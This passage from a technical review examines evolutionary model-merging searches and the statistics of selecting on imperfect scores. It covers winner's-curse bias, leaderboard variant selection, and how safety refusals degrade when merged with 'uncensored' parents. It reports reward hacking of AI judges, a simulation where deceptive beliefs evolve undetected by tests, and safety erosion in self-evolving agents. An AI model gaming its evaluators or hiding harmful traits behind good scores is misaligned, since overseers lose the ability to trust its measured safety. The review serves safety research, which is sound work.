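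When the λ values are positive and add up to one, the prediction for every question lies between those for the parents. With other values, the estimator can predict that a merge beats both parents, but it still allows only certain combinations of abilities. With two parents, these combinations lie on a plane within the 15-dimensional space. If clashing changes destroyed one skill that both parents had and left their other skills intact, the merge would normally fall outside that plane. The estimator would then give it the wrong abilities, and with 20 questions out of 1,000, almost all of its score would be predicted from them.

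Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that interference between weights suggests non-linear effects. They defend the assumption by saying they are interested only in merges that improve on their parents. But a search also has to detect damaged merges in order to reject them. They checked their estimators on six merged models already on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where people have little reason to submit a badly damaged model.

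The paper also proves that if the estimate is within ε of the full score for every candidate, the best estimated score is within ε of the best full score. The candidate with the best estimate can still have a full score up to 2ε below the best, because its estimate may be too high and the estimate for the best candidate too low. An estimator that is always accurate to within three points could therefore select a merge six points worse than the best one available.

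*Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library with 19 evolutionary algorithms and six merging methods. At the time, MergeKit's only evolutionary algorithm was CMA-ES. Mergenetic users can choose among more than 8,000 existing test tasks or write their own fitness function, so they could include a safety test. The paper's two demonstrations use only maths and science questions.

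### Ranking candidates on several objectives

A developer who wants a model to be good at two tasks can average its scores, but has to decide in advance how much each task counts. A multi-objective search keeps the scores separate. One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

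Mencattini and colleagues used NSGA-II, a multi-objective genetic algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002. Suppose it has to keep three of the following five merges. The scores are invented.

| Merge | Maths | Japanese | Average | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 1 | infinite |
| B | 50 | 40 | 45 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 48 | 44 | 46 | 1 | 1.17 |
| D | 30 | 60 | 45 | 1 | infinite |
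| E | 40 | 35 | 37.5 | 2 | not needed |

The algorithm first sorts the merges into fronts. The first front contains every merge that no other merge dominates. B beats E on both tasks, so E is not on it. The other four are, since each gain in maths among them comes with a loss in Japanese. The algorithm then sets these four aside and repeats the step, which puts E, the only merge left, on the second front.

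It then fills the places from the first front. Four merges compete for three places, so it prefers those in less crowded parts of the front. The merges at the two ends, A and D, get an infinite crowding distance and always stay. For the others, the algorithm takes the gap between the two neighbours on each task, divides it by the range of scores on that task, and adds the results:

- B: (60 − 48)/30 + (44 − 20)/40 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.00
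- C: (50 − 30)/30 + (60 − 40)/40 = 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.17

NSGA-II keeps A, C and D. Selection by average score would have kept B, C and D and lost the best maths model.

To produce the next generation, the algorithm draws pairs of survivors at random. In each pair, the one on the better front becomes a parent. If both are on the same front, the less crowded one does. The algorithm combines and slightly alters the parents' settings to make new candidates, then selects the next survivors from the old and new candidates together. At the end, the developer gets a front of models and has to choose one.

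Mencattini and colleagues used this method to merge Italian, German and Dutch models with their common base model, Mistral-7B, which served as the English model. The four objectives were the scores in each language on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The search ran for seven generations of 25 candidates. On separate test questions, the merge they reported beat each language's own model, scoring 69% against 61% in Italian, 79% against 75% in English, 72% against 61% in German and 69% against 50% in Dutch.

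The fitness scores used only 20 questions per language, so a raw score near 65% has a standard error of about 11 points, and luck can easily decide whether one merge dominates a similar one. Adding objectives also weakens the ranking, because fewer candidates match or beat another on every objective and more of them tie in the first front.

### Keeping the population diverse

Merging two models from a population produces a model between them, so repeated merging makes the population more alike. Once the models are nearly identical, merging them achieves nothing. Abrantes and colleagues designed a genetic algorithm, M2N2, to delay this. It keeps an archive of models, merges two at a time, and adds the result to the archive if it is better than the worst model in it.

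Each merge has a random split point in the list of weights. If the weights before that point are 80% one parent and 20% the other, the weights after it are 20% and 80%. Merging the resulting model again can add another split, so the search can build a complicated pattern without anyone dividing the layers into groups beforehand.

M2N2 also limits how much credit the population can earn from each question. For questions marked right or wrong, a model's fitness is

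Σⱼ sⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

where sⱼ is 1 if the model answers question j correctly and 0 otherwise, zⱼ is the number of models in the archive that answer it correctly, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Models that solve the same question therefore share one point.

| | Questions solved | Accuracy | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 |
| Model Y | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 |
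| Model Z | 4, 5 | 40% | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Model Z has the lowest accuracy but the highest fitness, because no other model in the archive can answer questions 4 and 5. When Abrantes and colleagues weakened this competition in an experiment on handwritten digits, the search improved faster at first but ended with worse models.

The algorithm picks the first parent by fitness and the second by an attraction score, which counts the questions that the second can answer and the first can't, with more weight on questions that few models solve. If X is the first parent, Z has an attraction score of 2 and Y has a score of 0, so M2N2 would merge X with Z.

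In the main language-model experiment, the parents were WizardMath-7B, a maths model, and AgentEvol-7B, which carries out tasks in simulated environments. The fitness function used 1,319 training questions from GSM8K and 100 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each method evaluated 1,000 candidates, which took about a day on four H100 processors. The table gives average test scores over three runs, with the standard deviation of the overall average.

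| | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 ± 0.6 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 ± 1.1 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 ± 1.3 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 ± 0.5 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 ± 2.0 |
| CMA-ES | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 ± 1.3 |

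MAP-Elites preserves variety by dividing the possible models into a grid, here by their maths and shopping scores, and keeping the best model in each cell. But this also reserves places for models that are bad at both tasks. The plain genetic algorithm's archive, by contrast, collapsed to practically a single model.

M2N2 leads both by about 3.4 points. Abrantes and colleagues describe attraction and split points as crucial, but removing attraction lowered the average by only about 0.5 points, less than the variation between runs. CMA-ES scored low in a search over one mixing ratio for each of 32 layers, which doesn't show that it is bad at merging in general. Even the best merge lost almost half of WizardMath's maths score. The fitness questions came from the GSM8K training set, which Akiba and colleagues had avoided because maths models had often trained on it.

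Another experiment merged four image generators and selected only on Japanese captions. The merged model could still follow English prompts, and its images from matching Japanese and English prompts were more alike than any parent's (a similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the Japanese parent). Abrantes and colleagues present this as evidence that merging preserves abilities outside the fitness function. But the other three parents had trained mainly on English prompts, so most of the parents were already good at English.

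### Learning where to search

Bayesian optimisation uses all the scores so far to predict which untested recipe is most promising, so a search has to build fewer merges. Liu and colleagues used it to weight pairs of checkpoints, which meant choosing only one number at a time. The prediction becomes much harder with many settings. The method also usually tests only one or a few recipes at a time, while an evolutionary search can score a whole generation in parallel. MERGE³ predicts how an existing merge would do on questions it has not been given, so a developer could use it together with Bayesian optimisation.

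Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGM*, also use the full history of a search, but they train small neural networks to propose new recipes. A recipe consists of one weight for each parent. For N parents, the method works as follows:

1. Score 2N recipes, including an equal average, each parent alone, and random weights.
2. Label the top 30% of all recipes so far as winners and the rest as losers.
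3. Train one network to turn losers into recipes close to the average winner, and a second to reverse the change. The training penalises them if a recipe doesn't survive the round trip, which discourages the first network from turning every loser into the same recipe.
4. Apply the first network to the current population, score the new recipes, and keep the best 2N. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
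5. Build the N best merges, use them as the parents for a new round, and start again.

With ten parents and two rounds of three iterations, the search scores 160 merges, usually on 200 questions each, for a total of 32,000 answers, compared with over a million in Sakana AI's search. The table compares EvoGM with the strongest competing search in each experiment. PSO-Merging and Model Swarm move candidates towards the best positions found so far. The scores at 1.5 billion parameters are averages over four runs.

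| Parents | EvoGM | Strongest competing search |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 1.5-billion-parameter language models | 42.1 | 40.2 (PSO-Merging) |
| Ten 8-billion-parameter language models | 60.3 | 59.3 (Model Swarm) |
| Eight small FLAN-T5 language models | 82.4 | 81.2 (PSO-Merging) |
| Twenty image classifiers | 63.6 | 62.7 (CMA-ES) |

The first two rows come from separate searches for each of eight benchmarks, so no single model achieved those averages. With the 8-billion-parameter models, choosing the best individual parent gave 60.0, and the search added only 0.3 points.

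Jiang and colleagues also searched for one 1.5-billion-parameter model that would do well on all eight benchmarks. They report an average of 38.0 for EvoGM and 37.5 for CMA-ES, but these figures include scores on the validation questions that guided the search. On the test questions alone, the averages work out to 35.5 for EvoGM, 34.9 for CMA-ES and 34.7 for task arithmetic.

With the same budget, EvoGM and CMA-ES produced merged image classifiers whose average scores were less than one point apart but whose scores on some individual tasks differed widely. On photographs of house numbers, the CMA-ES merge scored 89.6% and the EvoGM merge 45.6%. On satellite images, the EvoGM merge scored 81.1% and the CMA-ES merge 48.3%.

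### Searching beyond the parents

All these searches build their models from the parents' weights. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, use a merge only as a starting point. Their method, MERGEvolve, makes ten copies, adds small random noise to the weights of each, and scores them on 200 validation questions. It then changes the starting model:

new weights = current weights + (c/Nσ) × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_Nε_N)

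Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, wᵢ depends on the copy's rank, N is the number of copies, σ sets the size of the noise, and c is a learning rate. The model moves towards the noise in the better copies and away from the noise in the worse ones. After ten repetitions, the search has scored 100 noisy copies, in addition to the ten fine-tuned models used for the starting merge.

The result no longer has to be a mixture of the parents, so it can have behaviour that none of them had. Each repetition also ranks only ten random directions, so the scores give very little information about any individual weight, and most of the change in a given weight is probably due to chance.

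Wang and colleagues describe MERGEvolve's results as competitive with advanced merging methods, and found that a good starting merge was critical. But their account of that merge is inconsistent. Their proof that it is an average of the fine-tuned models requires the parameter c to equal the number of models, yet they list it as 0.00001. If that value also applied to the merging stage, the starting point would be almost identical to the base model.

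### What the fitness functions measured

| | Fitness benchmarks | Merges scored per search | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mencattini and colleagues | Maths in one language, or science questions in four | 175 | None |
| Abrantes and colleagues, language models | Maths and web shopping | 1,000 | None |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen models | Eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and abstention | 160 with ten parents | TruthfulQA and AbstainQA, but no refusal test |
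| Wang and colleagues | Thirteen tests, including maths, coding, translation and recognising emotions | 100 | None |

Jiang and colleagues classify TruthfulQA and AbstainQA as safety tests. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and AbstainQA checks whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Neither checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model could do well on both and still explain how to make a weapon.

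Including these tests in the fitness function did not reliably protect even the traits they measure. The model that EvoGM evolved for all eight benchmarks scored 39.7% on TruthfulQA, below the base model's 42.5%, although its AbstainQA score rose from 10.1% to 13.0%. An equal average of the ten parents scored much lower, with 28.3% on TruthfulQA and 4.8% on AbstainQA.

Wang and colleagues started with a model that had more safety training, Gemma-2-2b-it, a chat model that Google had trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on ten kinds of data, merged the resulting models and added noise to the weights, but none of their 13 benchmarks would detect a change in refusals.

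## What selection on a score does to everything else

The merging searches described so far did not test refusals, but basic statistics can predict some effects of ranking candidates by a single score. The winner's score will usually overstate its true performance, and other traits will change if they correlate with the score across the candidates.

### Why the winning score is too high

A benchmark score depends partly on a model's ability and partly on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. If a model would answer a share p of all similar questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n of them is √(p(1 − p)/n). Sakana AI's search for a Japanese maths model used 1,069 questions. For a model with accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1,069) = 0.0153, or about 1.5 percentage points.

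A single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but a search keeps the candidate with the highest of many scores, and that candidate was probably lucky with the questions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares a similar effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

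Suppose all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The table shows how far, on average, the highest score would exceed the winner's true ability.

| Candidates | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points, with 1,069 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.0 |

The top scorer among 1,000 equally good candidates would look five points better than it is, even though the search had achieved nothing. Using fewer questions makes this much worse. With 20 questions, the standard error is 11 points, and the top scorer among 175 equally good candidates would look nearly 30 points better than it is.

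In a real merging search, the bias is smaller because the errors are correlated. All the candidates answer the same questions, and merges with similar settings get mostly the same ones right. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises together, which doesn't affect the choice of winner. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates can make one of them win by luck. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, it falls from five points to 2.5. Late in a search, the candidates may be nearly identical, so r could be even higher.

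Real differences between the candidates also reduce the bias. Suppose their true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 2.25) = 3.35 points, and the best of 1,000 is on average 10.9 points above the mean. Ability accounts for 9/11.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, so about 8.7 points of that lead are real and 2.2 are luck.

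The closer the candidates' scores are, the more selection depends on luck. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 158 benchmarks using results from 117 models. They found that the best models now score so close together on many established tests that small gaps are often noise. On the maths test GSM8K, 38% of the pairs of models differed by no more than 2% of the range between the highest and lowest scores. Most of those models were much stronger than the ones in merging searches, and GSM8K is still hard enough to show real differences between the models in those searches.

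Testing the winner on held-out questions, which played no part in the search, corrects the bias. The winner's luck on the search questions doesn't carry over, so its new score is as likely to be too low as too high. That score still has a random error, which is about 3 points for the 250 questions in Sakana AI's final test. The bias returns if a developer tries several finalists on the held-out questions and reports the best result.

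### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies can select among models in the same way before they publish a score. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts these votes into ratings, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many private variants there and were free to publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

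To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the ratings were not evidence of a real difference. This is true, but a company with two such ratings could still publish the higher one.

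The two sides also disagree about the size of the bias. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depend entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, enough to win about 52% of the time.

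Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains part of the gap. Arena simulated identical submissions, so its 11 points come entirely from luck. Variants that a company trains differently also differ in quality, and Arena considers helping to find the best one part of a benchmark's job. This is the same distinction as the one between the 8.7 real points and the 2.2 lucky ones in the example above. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

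Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and these act as a held-out test. It said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes correct the rating, but by then the company has already chosen its model. If voters tend to prefer long answers, for instance, the top-rated of 27 variants will probably write long answers, whether or not the company wanted that.

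### How other traits change with the score

The size of such a side effect depends on three quantities. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and safety across the candidates, and σ the standard deviation of safety. If the two traits follow a joint normal distribution, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected safety ρσz above average. The winner's score is, on average, i standard deviations above the mean, where i is the selection intensity. Therefore

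expected change in safety = ρ × σ × i

The middle column of the first table gives the selection intensities, such as 2.5 for the best of 100. Suppose we measure safety as the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses, and this percentage has a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of −0.3 with the benchmark score. Choosing the best of 100 candidates then lowers the expected refusal rate by about 3.8 points (−0.3 × 5 × 2.5 = −3.75). The standard deviation and correlation are invented for illustration.

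If the correlation is zero, the expected loss is zero no matter how hard the search selects. With a correlation of +0.3, refusals would rise by 3.8 points even though nobody selected for them. If all the candidates were equally safe, σ would be zero and selection could not change safety.

These are averages, but a developer gets only one winner. Even with a correlation of zero, there is a 16% chance that the winner's refusal rate on harmful requests is at least 5 percentage points below the average candidate's. With a correlation of −0.3, the chance is about 40%. In either case, the developer could not detect the drop from the benchmark score.

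In a merging search, the correlation between score and refusal depends on the parents. Suppose one parent is good at maths but answers harmful requests readily, while the other is weaker at maths but refuses them. Recipes that give more weight to the maths parent will tend to score higher and refuse less, which makes the correlation negative. If the maths parent also has the better safety training, the correlation will probably be positive. A correlation measured in one search may therefore not hold in another with different parents.

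Noise in the scores weakens both the intended effect of selection and its side effects. If luck accounts for most of the differences in scores, the winner is not much better at maths than the average candidate, and its refusals will not have changed much either. A more accurate benchmark selects more effectively for maths ability, but it also increases the expected change in any trait correlated with that ability.

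### Merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The best public record of such correlations comes from Labonne's Automerger, which merges random pairs of top models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* compares the scores of 110 of these merges on four groups of tests. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were negatively correlated with the other scores. Choosing the merge that does best on the other tests would therefore tend to lower the TruthfulQA score.

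This is evidence that merges can have the kind of negative correlation that makes selection harmful, but TruthfulQA doesn't measure refusals. Many of the 110 merges also shared a parent, so they were not independent. And all the parents came from the top 20 of a leaderboard that ranked models by average score. This can produce a negative correlation by itself, because a model with a low score on one test needs high scores on others to reach the top 20.

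In *AutoMerger created the best 7B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard*, Labonne describes one of the winners, YamshadowExperiment28-7B, which was the top 7-billion-parameter model on that leaderboard for a week. AutoMerger had made it by merging YamShadow-7B, itself an earlier automatic merge, with another leading model. On a different leaderboard it ranked only ninth among AutoMerger's models, although the scores were close, and it did not do particularly well on two of the test collections there. It also failed several maths and reasoning problems that Labonne tried, and sometimes repeated a formatting marker for no reason. He suspected that it had overfitted the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found this unsurprising after 156 random merges.

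Some users in a Hugging Face discussion, *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, suspected another cause. They thought many models had seen a few of the test questions in training and that merging added these small advantages together, but they did not test this. If they were right, a held-out set drawn from the same public benchmark might not reveal the problem.

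But the same merge beat all of Labonne's earlier models and several much larger ones on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, even though the leaderboard had not selected for this. Sakana AI's search scored models only on maths, and its main merge also improved on average at other Japanese tasks. The formula allows for such gains, since a correlation can be positive, and different abilities often improve together. These results are evidence against the idea that selection on one score generally damages a model. They are weak evidence about refusals, because a model can get better at language tasks without refusing harmful requests.

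### How much weight safety needs

A developer can include a safety score in the fitness function. To see how much weight it needs, express capability and safety in standard deviations from their averages, and define

fitness = capability + w × safety

The covariance of fitness with safety is then ρ + w, and the variance of fitness is 1 + w² + 2ρw. Applying the same formula as before, with fitness as the score, gives

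expected change in safety = i × (ρ + w) / √(1 + w² + 2ρw)

in standard deviations of safety. The square root is always positive, so the sign depends only on ρ + w. With ρ = −0.3, expected safety falls when w is below 0.3, stays the same at 0.3 and rises above it. The table continues the example of the best of 100 candidates, with a standard deviation of 5 points for safety.

| Weight w | Capability gain (standard deviations) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
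|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | −3.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.49 | −2.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.38 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | +2.6 |
| 1 | 1.48 | +7.4 |

In this illustration, a weight of 0.3 removes the expected safety loss and reduces the capability gain by less than 5%. The reduction would be larger if the negative correlation were stronger. At a correlation of −0.8, removing the loss would take a weight of 0.8 and reduce the gain by 40%.

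The weight of 0.3 applies to standardised scores. If capability has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and safety one of 5, a developer who adds raw percentages needs to give safety a weight of 0.3 × 3/5 = 0.18 for the same effect. The developer also has to estimate the correlation, for instance from the first candidates in the search. The correlation may change as the search moves to different recipes.

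The changes in the table are relative to the average candidate, which may be less safe than the parents. If the safest parent refuses 95% of harmful requests and the average merge only 80%, a weight of 0.3 leaves the expected refusal rate at 80%. Getting back to 95% would require a larger weight and at least some candidates that safe.

### When the safety score is only a proxy

A refusal test covers a limited list of requests, and a judge model may mark some of the answers wrongly. The search therefore selects for a measured safety score, which is only a proxy for real safety. With this proxy in the fitness function, real safety stops falling when

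w = −(correlation of capability with real safety) / (correlation of the proxy with real safety)

If these correlations are −0.3 and 0.6, the developer needs a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3. If the proxy correlation is only 0.3, the weight has to be 1. If the proxy is unrelated to real safety, no weight on it helps.

The proxy can also rise while real safety falls. Suppose capability also has a correlation of −0.3 with the proxy, and the developer chooses a weight of 0.4. In the best of 100 candidates, measured safety would be expected to rise by 1.3 points and real safety to fall by 0.8. To notice this, the developer would need a safety test that the search had not used.

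These calculations assume that the proxy is equally informative at every level. But the result of a search for the highest score depends mostly on how informative the proxy is at the very top, where a few candidates may owe their scores to a flaw in the test. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 exploits such a flaw and always gets the highest score, whatever its real quality. The chance that such a candidate wins rises with the size of the search, from 1% with 10 candidates to 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

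### Best-of-n selection and its errors

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and a program returns the highest-scoring one. This method selects answers instead of models, but in both cases a program picks the candidate that does best on an imperfect score.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues studied how a reward model's score can keep rising while real quality first improves and then gets worse. Khalaf and colleagues later proved that, under certain conditions, expected quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

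Which of these happens depends on the reward model's largest errors, according to *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats each score as true quality plus an error and assumes that quality has an upper limit.

| Distribution of errors | Expected quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace, with more large errors | Rises, then levels off |
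| Student's t, with some extremely large errors | Eventually returns to the level of a random answer |
| Normal, but with larger errors for bad answers | Can fall below the level of a random answer |

How strongly a high score favors the better answer depends on the distribution of errors. An answer with a quality of 1 needs an error of 9 to score 10, and an answer with a quality of 0 needs an error of 10. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a score of 10 is strong evidence for the better answer. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely. Under the same distribution, the ratio falls to 1.04 at a score of 100, which is almost no evidence of which answer is better.

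Gui and colleagues also give an exact formula for the effect of n. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at rank u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. Then

expected quality of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the highest ranks as n grows. With 64 answers, the winner has about an even chance of coming from the top 1%. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still work badly for this kind of selection. Expected quality can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere.

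To see how often this happens in practice, the researchers tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. With one reward model, accuracy was highest when it chose from two answers (n = 2) and was 5.9 points lower at n = 32. With three others, selection reduced accuracy from the start, leaving it between 7.6 and 17.1 points lower at n = 32 than with a single answer. Choosing a limit for n on half of the data and applying it to the other half recovered about 9 points across those six combinations.

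The other 59 combinations showed no such failure, so selecting on an imperfect score does not usually backfire at this scale. This does not guarantee the same result at a larger scale. In simulations with a mild form of Student's t errors, quality was still rising at n = 512, although the theory predicts that it must eventually fall.

A merging search scores each model by its average over many questions, so the chance errors are probably close to normally distributed and the search should benefit from more candidates. Loopholes, such as the faulty puzzles that Xu and colleagues had to fix, are more dangerous than chance errors. Memorised test questions could have a similar effect. A safety judge that marks every short or garbled answer as safe would create a loophole in the safety score.

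### Selection over many generations

Best-of-n can return only an answer the model has already written. An evolutionary search builds new candidates from its winners, so small changes can add up. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes between selecting once from a fixed set and repeatedly revising a system against the same scorer, where later versions can inherit an exploit. In one example, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

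The formula for a single round also applies to each generation. Suppose a search keeps the better half of its candidates each time, a selection intensity of 0.8. With a correlation of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 5 points, each generation loses 0.3 × 5 × 0.8 = 1.2 points of safety. If nothing else changed, ten generations would lose 12 points. But merging makes the candidates more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. If the spread of safety shrank by a fifth in each generation, the total loss would level off at 6 points. Mutations or further training could restore the variation and let the losses continue.

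*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, gives a more pessimistic calculation. A model that loses 1% of its safety compliance in each generation keeps about 60% of it after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰), though the constant rate of loss is an assumption. The survey also argues that evaluation favours capability over safety whenever the fitness function leaves safety out. This is true only if capability and safety are negatively correlated among the candidates. The survey cites evidence that safety training reduces reasoning performance as a reason to expect that correlation.

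*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection over many generations using simulated models rather than real ones. Each model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had a true value and an effect on the model's alignment test score. Models with higher scores left more copies. When true values and test effects were uncorrelated, about 35% of the beliefs at the end were deceptive, meaning harmful but good for the test score. When they were perfectly correlated, none were. Final scores were about 0.4 in both cases, so the test could not distinguish a population with many deceptive beliefs from one with none.

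In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups, one of them mostly deceptive. When that group supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, 32% of the final ones were deceptive. This overstates the increase somewhat, because the final figure also includes high-scoring harmful beliefs from the other two groups. Deception fell significantly only when the simulation combined mutation with changing test questions and an evaluator that improved over time.

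No published study appears to have tracked refusals in real models over several rounds of merging and selection. The closest measurements come from repeated training. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three chat models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on reasoning problems that the models had generated themselves, with no reward for safety. The models refused 96–99% of 520 harmful requests at the start and about 70–75% after 500 training steps. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, and then the rate levelled off.

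*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI agents that store past experience and reuse it in later tasks. The attack success rate, measured every 20 steps, rose sharply and then stayed high. No model returned to its initial level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

Most of the damage in both experiments came early, so neither supports a constant loss per generation. If merging searches behave the same way, a developer who waits until the last generation to test safety will find the damage long after it happened. They may not, because gradient training can move a model's weights in any direction, while most merging searches can only recombine changes that the parents already have. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), another survey, recommends checking safety separately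 from capability after each update, and notes that the safety-related properties of several parents can interact in a merge.

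## What merging does to the parents' safety training

A search over merge recipes can only choose from the models that merging produces, so its effect on safety depends partly on how a single merge affects refusals. Earlier work, including a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, found that merging could weaken refusals, but nearly all of it used fixed harmful prompts. The most detailed measurements come from SkillSafe-Bench, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026. They varied the parents, merge method and merge strength separately, then attacked some of the merged models.

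### 120 merges with one added parent

The researchers started from three open chat models that already had safety training: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They merged each model separately with two fine-tuned versions of it. One was a maths version that the researchers had trained on ordinary problems, and the other was a public "uncensored" version whose makers had removed most of its refusals. They used four merging methods at five strengths each, which gave 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120 merges.

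Each merged model responded to the 400 HarmBench requests, and the same two judges marked the responses. The table gives the attack success rates for task arithmetic at each strength λ.

| Base and added parent | Before merging | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Qwen, uncensored | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
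| Llama, maths | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Llama, uncensored | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, maths | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, uncensored | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Averaged over the four methods, the maths parent lowered the rate to as little as 0.09 on Qwen and 0.07 on Llama, while the uncensored parent raised it to 0.61 on Qwen and 0.54 on Llama. On Mistral, both parents raised it to between 0.51 and 0.65.

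At λ = 1 the merge is identical to the added parent, so the last column doesn't describe a blend. The earlier columns show how quickly refusals weaken as λ rises. At λ = 0.6, Qwen had made about 65% of the total rise towards its uncensored parent, but Llama only 38%. A developer therefore can't tell from a merge's proportions how much of the refusal training it keeps.

The last column also shows that Mistral's losses came from its maths parent, which had a rate of 0.65 before merging. Fine-tuning on maths had weakened the refusals, and the merged model inherited the loss. Ma and colleagues suggest that a base with weak safety training loses refusals in any merge, while a strongly trained one can be merged with a harmless parent without losing them. This is plausible but not well established, because Mistral was the only weakly trained base in the study.

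At each setting, results from the four merging methods differed by no more than 0.035, while the choice of parent changed them by up to 0.50. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the task vector and not from the merging algorithm. But each merge added only one task vector to its base. With a single vector, linear averaging and task arithmetic are the same formula, and TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve. The similar results are therefore weak evidence about merges of several parents, where the methods differ much more.

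### Why the maths merges looked safer

Maths problems contain nothing that would teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers had not expected the maths parent to help. They examined the answers and traced most of the apparent gain to requests for copyrighted text. HarmBench normally scores these requests by checking whether an answer reproduces the protected text word for word, but Ma and colleagues used their two judge models instead.

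They later rescored the answers to the 13 copyright requests in a random sample of 50. The judges had marked 21% of those answers as harmful, but the official check flagged none from either the unmerged models or the maths merges. Most of the fall from 0.20 to 0.09 on Qwen is therefore an artefact of the judging.

### Other parents for the same base

Ma and colleagues also merged several other models into Qwen by task arithmetic at λ = 0.6. Their static test used all 400 requests. The adaptive test ran the GCG attack on the 50 sampled requests, so its rates are much less precise.

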